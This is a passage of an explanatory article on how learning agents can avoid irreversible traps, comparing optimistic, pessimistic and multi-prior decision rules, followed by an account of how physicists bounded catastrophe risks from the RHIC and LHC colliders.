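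For a modest number of hypotheses and states, a designer can check in advance whether this process will find an optimal policy or get stuck. The safe set grows, as in SafeOpt, but it does so as the agent rules out hypotheses. The designer therefore needs a complete list of hypotheses, whereas SafeOpt needs a limit on how quickly the unknown function can change.

### An optimistic prior

In the 2018 debate Kosoy also proposed a formula that turns an ordinary universal prior into an optimistic one. The new weight of each environment is proportional to

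old weight × e^(−β × regret),

where the regret is how much less the agent would earn in that environment than the best policy for it, and β is a number that sets the degree of optimism. The formula is circular, because the agent's regret depends on its policy, its policy depends on the new weights, and these depend on the regret. A solution is a set of weights that is consistent with the behaviour it produces.

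Kosoy gave no worked example, but the two buttons can serve as one. Suppose the old weights are equal and β is 5. If the agent plans to press A, its regret is 0 in the world where A is safe and 1 in the other world. The formula divides the second world's weight by e⁵, or about 148, so the agent is more than 99 per cent sure that A is safe. Pressing A is the right choice given that belief. But if the agent had planned to press B, the formula would have made it equally sure that B was safe.

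The formula also has the agent make occasional mistakes or random moves, at a rate set by another parameter. In Armstrong's worlds, a patient agent that occasionally outputs 1 by accident loses almost nothing in Heaven, since its first accident reveals which world it is in, but it loses 0.01 per step in Hell. The formula therefore changes the odds on Hell from 101 to 101 × e^(−0.01β). With β = 1 the odds are about 100 to 1, and the agent still prefers to output 0. With β = 3 they are 98 to 1, just below the break-even ratio of 99, so the agent deliberately outputs 1, even though only the designer's choice of β has changed and the agent has no new evidence.

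The critic called the proposal a hack because the agent assumes the environment will be good to it "in a magical fashion". The critic compared this to assuming, without a theory of gravity, that objects tend to end up lower than expected. The button example supports the criticism, since the agent becomes confident in whichever button it was going to press.

The critic preferred to start from specific facts that make traps avoidable in our universe. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally, and most effects of an action dissipate after a while. Small things often behave like big ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. When small changes have large, predictable effects, as in a computer, an intelligent agent has often built and maintained the system, and other agents can learn how it works. Kosoy found these principles reasonable and summed up several of them by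 saying that people can effectively reverse most changes as long as nobody pushes the environment too hard.

Kosoy added another candidate, nature's tendency to follow analytic functions. The exact values of such a function in one region determine its values everywhere else. A prior that allowed only analytic laws would exclude a program clause such as "if the robot ever leaves its charger, give it no more reward", which no experience on the charger will test. But measurements contain errors, and small errors in one region can allow very different values far away. Neither Kosoy nor the critic had a finished theory of which prior these facts imply.

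### Optimists, pessimists and sets of priors

A designer can also build optimism or pessimism into the rule for choosing actions and leave the beliefs unchanged. Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter did this in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (2015). In the simplest case, their agent has a finite list of deterministic environments, with no prior weights. From the environments still consistent with its history, it picks the one where it could earn the most and follows the best plan for that environment. If the plan earns less than predicted, at least one environment is ruled out, so an agent that starts with 100 environments can fall short at most 99 times. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that optimistic agents of this kind are vulnerable to traps.

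Cohen and Hutter took the opposite approach in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent selects environments in order of current weight, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight passes a threshold such as 95 per cent. It judges every plan by how well it would do in the worst of these environments, and sometimes hands control to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen explain that the agent's performance provably matches the mentor's in the limit, with no guarantee of how soon, and that its safety bound is looser than that of their own Golden Handcuffs agent.

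A third family of rules uses several priors at once. Under max-min expected utility, which economists have studied extensively, the agent calculates each plan's expected reward under every prior in a set and chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward is highest. In related later work by Kosoy, each model assigns each decision a convex set of probability distributions, which is a set that contains every mixture of its members. A model can then specify some things and leave others open, which helps an agent that is much simpler than its world. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes how the research programme has developed since 2018.

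The next table applies these rules to Armstrong's Heaven and Hell, without mentors. Each set of priors allows the stated odds to be wrong by a given factor in either direction. The entries show whether the agent plays safe (outputs 0) or takes the risk (outputs 1).

| Rule | Odds of 101 to 1 on Hell | Even odds | Odds of 101 to 1 on Heaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
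| Optimist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pessimist, 95% threshold | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pessimist, 99.5% threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set of priors, factor of 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set of priors, factor of 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The optimist doesn't need weights, but the designer still has to write the list, and adding Heaven to it is enough to make the agent take the risk. The pessimist needs a list, weights and a threshold. At odds of 101 to 1 on Heaven, the choice between a 95 and a 99.5 per cent threshold determines whether it ever explores. With a set of priors, someone has to decide how wide the set should be. A set that included every universal prior would also include the dogmatic ones that can make almost any unfamiliar action look ruinous.

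### How physicists judged the risk from colliders

Physicists have faced a decision much like the one in Dai's example of an experiment that may destroy the universe. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Kosoy knew of only one earlier case in which a physics experiment had raised serious fears for the world. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

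Before RHIC started, the laboratory commissioned a safety review, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues published as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000). They considered whether the collisions might create a black hole, tip empty space into a more stable state that would spread at nearly the speed of light, or produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter it touched into more of itself.

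The reviewers calculated that the gravitational effects of a collision would be far too weak to create a black hole. For the other two dangers, they combined theory with evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Nuclei in cosmic rays have been colliding with each other and with the Moon for billions of years without destroying the Moon. The physicists could therefore learn about a dangerous action from similar events that had already happened in nature.

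The strength of this evidence depends on how closely natural collisions match artificial ones. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving at high speed and might break up or pass through. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet or black hole could be left almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, in *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?* (1999), addressed this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough for stars to collect them, and the stars would then explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

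The same issue came up with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), estimated that cosmic rays had already produced about 100,000 LHC programmes' worth of collisions on Earth. That number alone isn't very reassuring. If each programme had a 3 in 100,000 chance of destroying the planet, the Earth would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving them all, and nobody could have made the estimate unless it had survived.

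Evidence from other bodies avoids the second problem and greatly increases the number of trials. Giddings and Mangano (2008) studied the possibility that the LHC might make tiny black holes that, contrary to what physicists expect, don't evaporate. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop such black holes even when they move fast. If these black holes grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed the stars, but astronomers observe very old stars of both kinds.

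In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent questioned whether the risk bounds for RHIC were low enough. He multiplied the main bound from Dar and colleagues, a probability of 2 in 100 million, by the world's population and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the RHIC review gave a limit of 60,000. Kent acknowledged that the reviewers didn't rely on this bound alone, because they considered their theoretical arguments enough to exclude a disaster.

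Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety review gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a faulty theory, an unsuitable model or a mistake in the calculation. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) P(flawed).

Suppose a review puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in 10,000, the risk from a flawed argument is one in 10 million, which is 100 times the review's estimate. Someone who puts that chance at one in 100 gets a total risk of about one in 100,000.

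That last number is a prior probability, because it is what someone believes about the danger if they set the argument aside. Evidence from cosmic rays makes the risk estimate depend less on this prior, but some dependence remains. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, since all of them would have to fail. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw and don't share a mistake, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The risk contributed by flawed arguments then falls to one in 10 billion for the first person and one in 100 million for the second.
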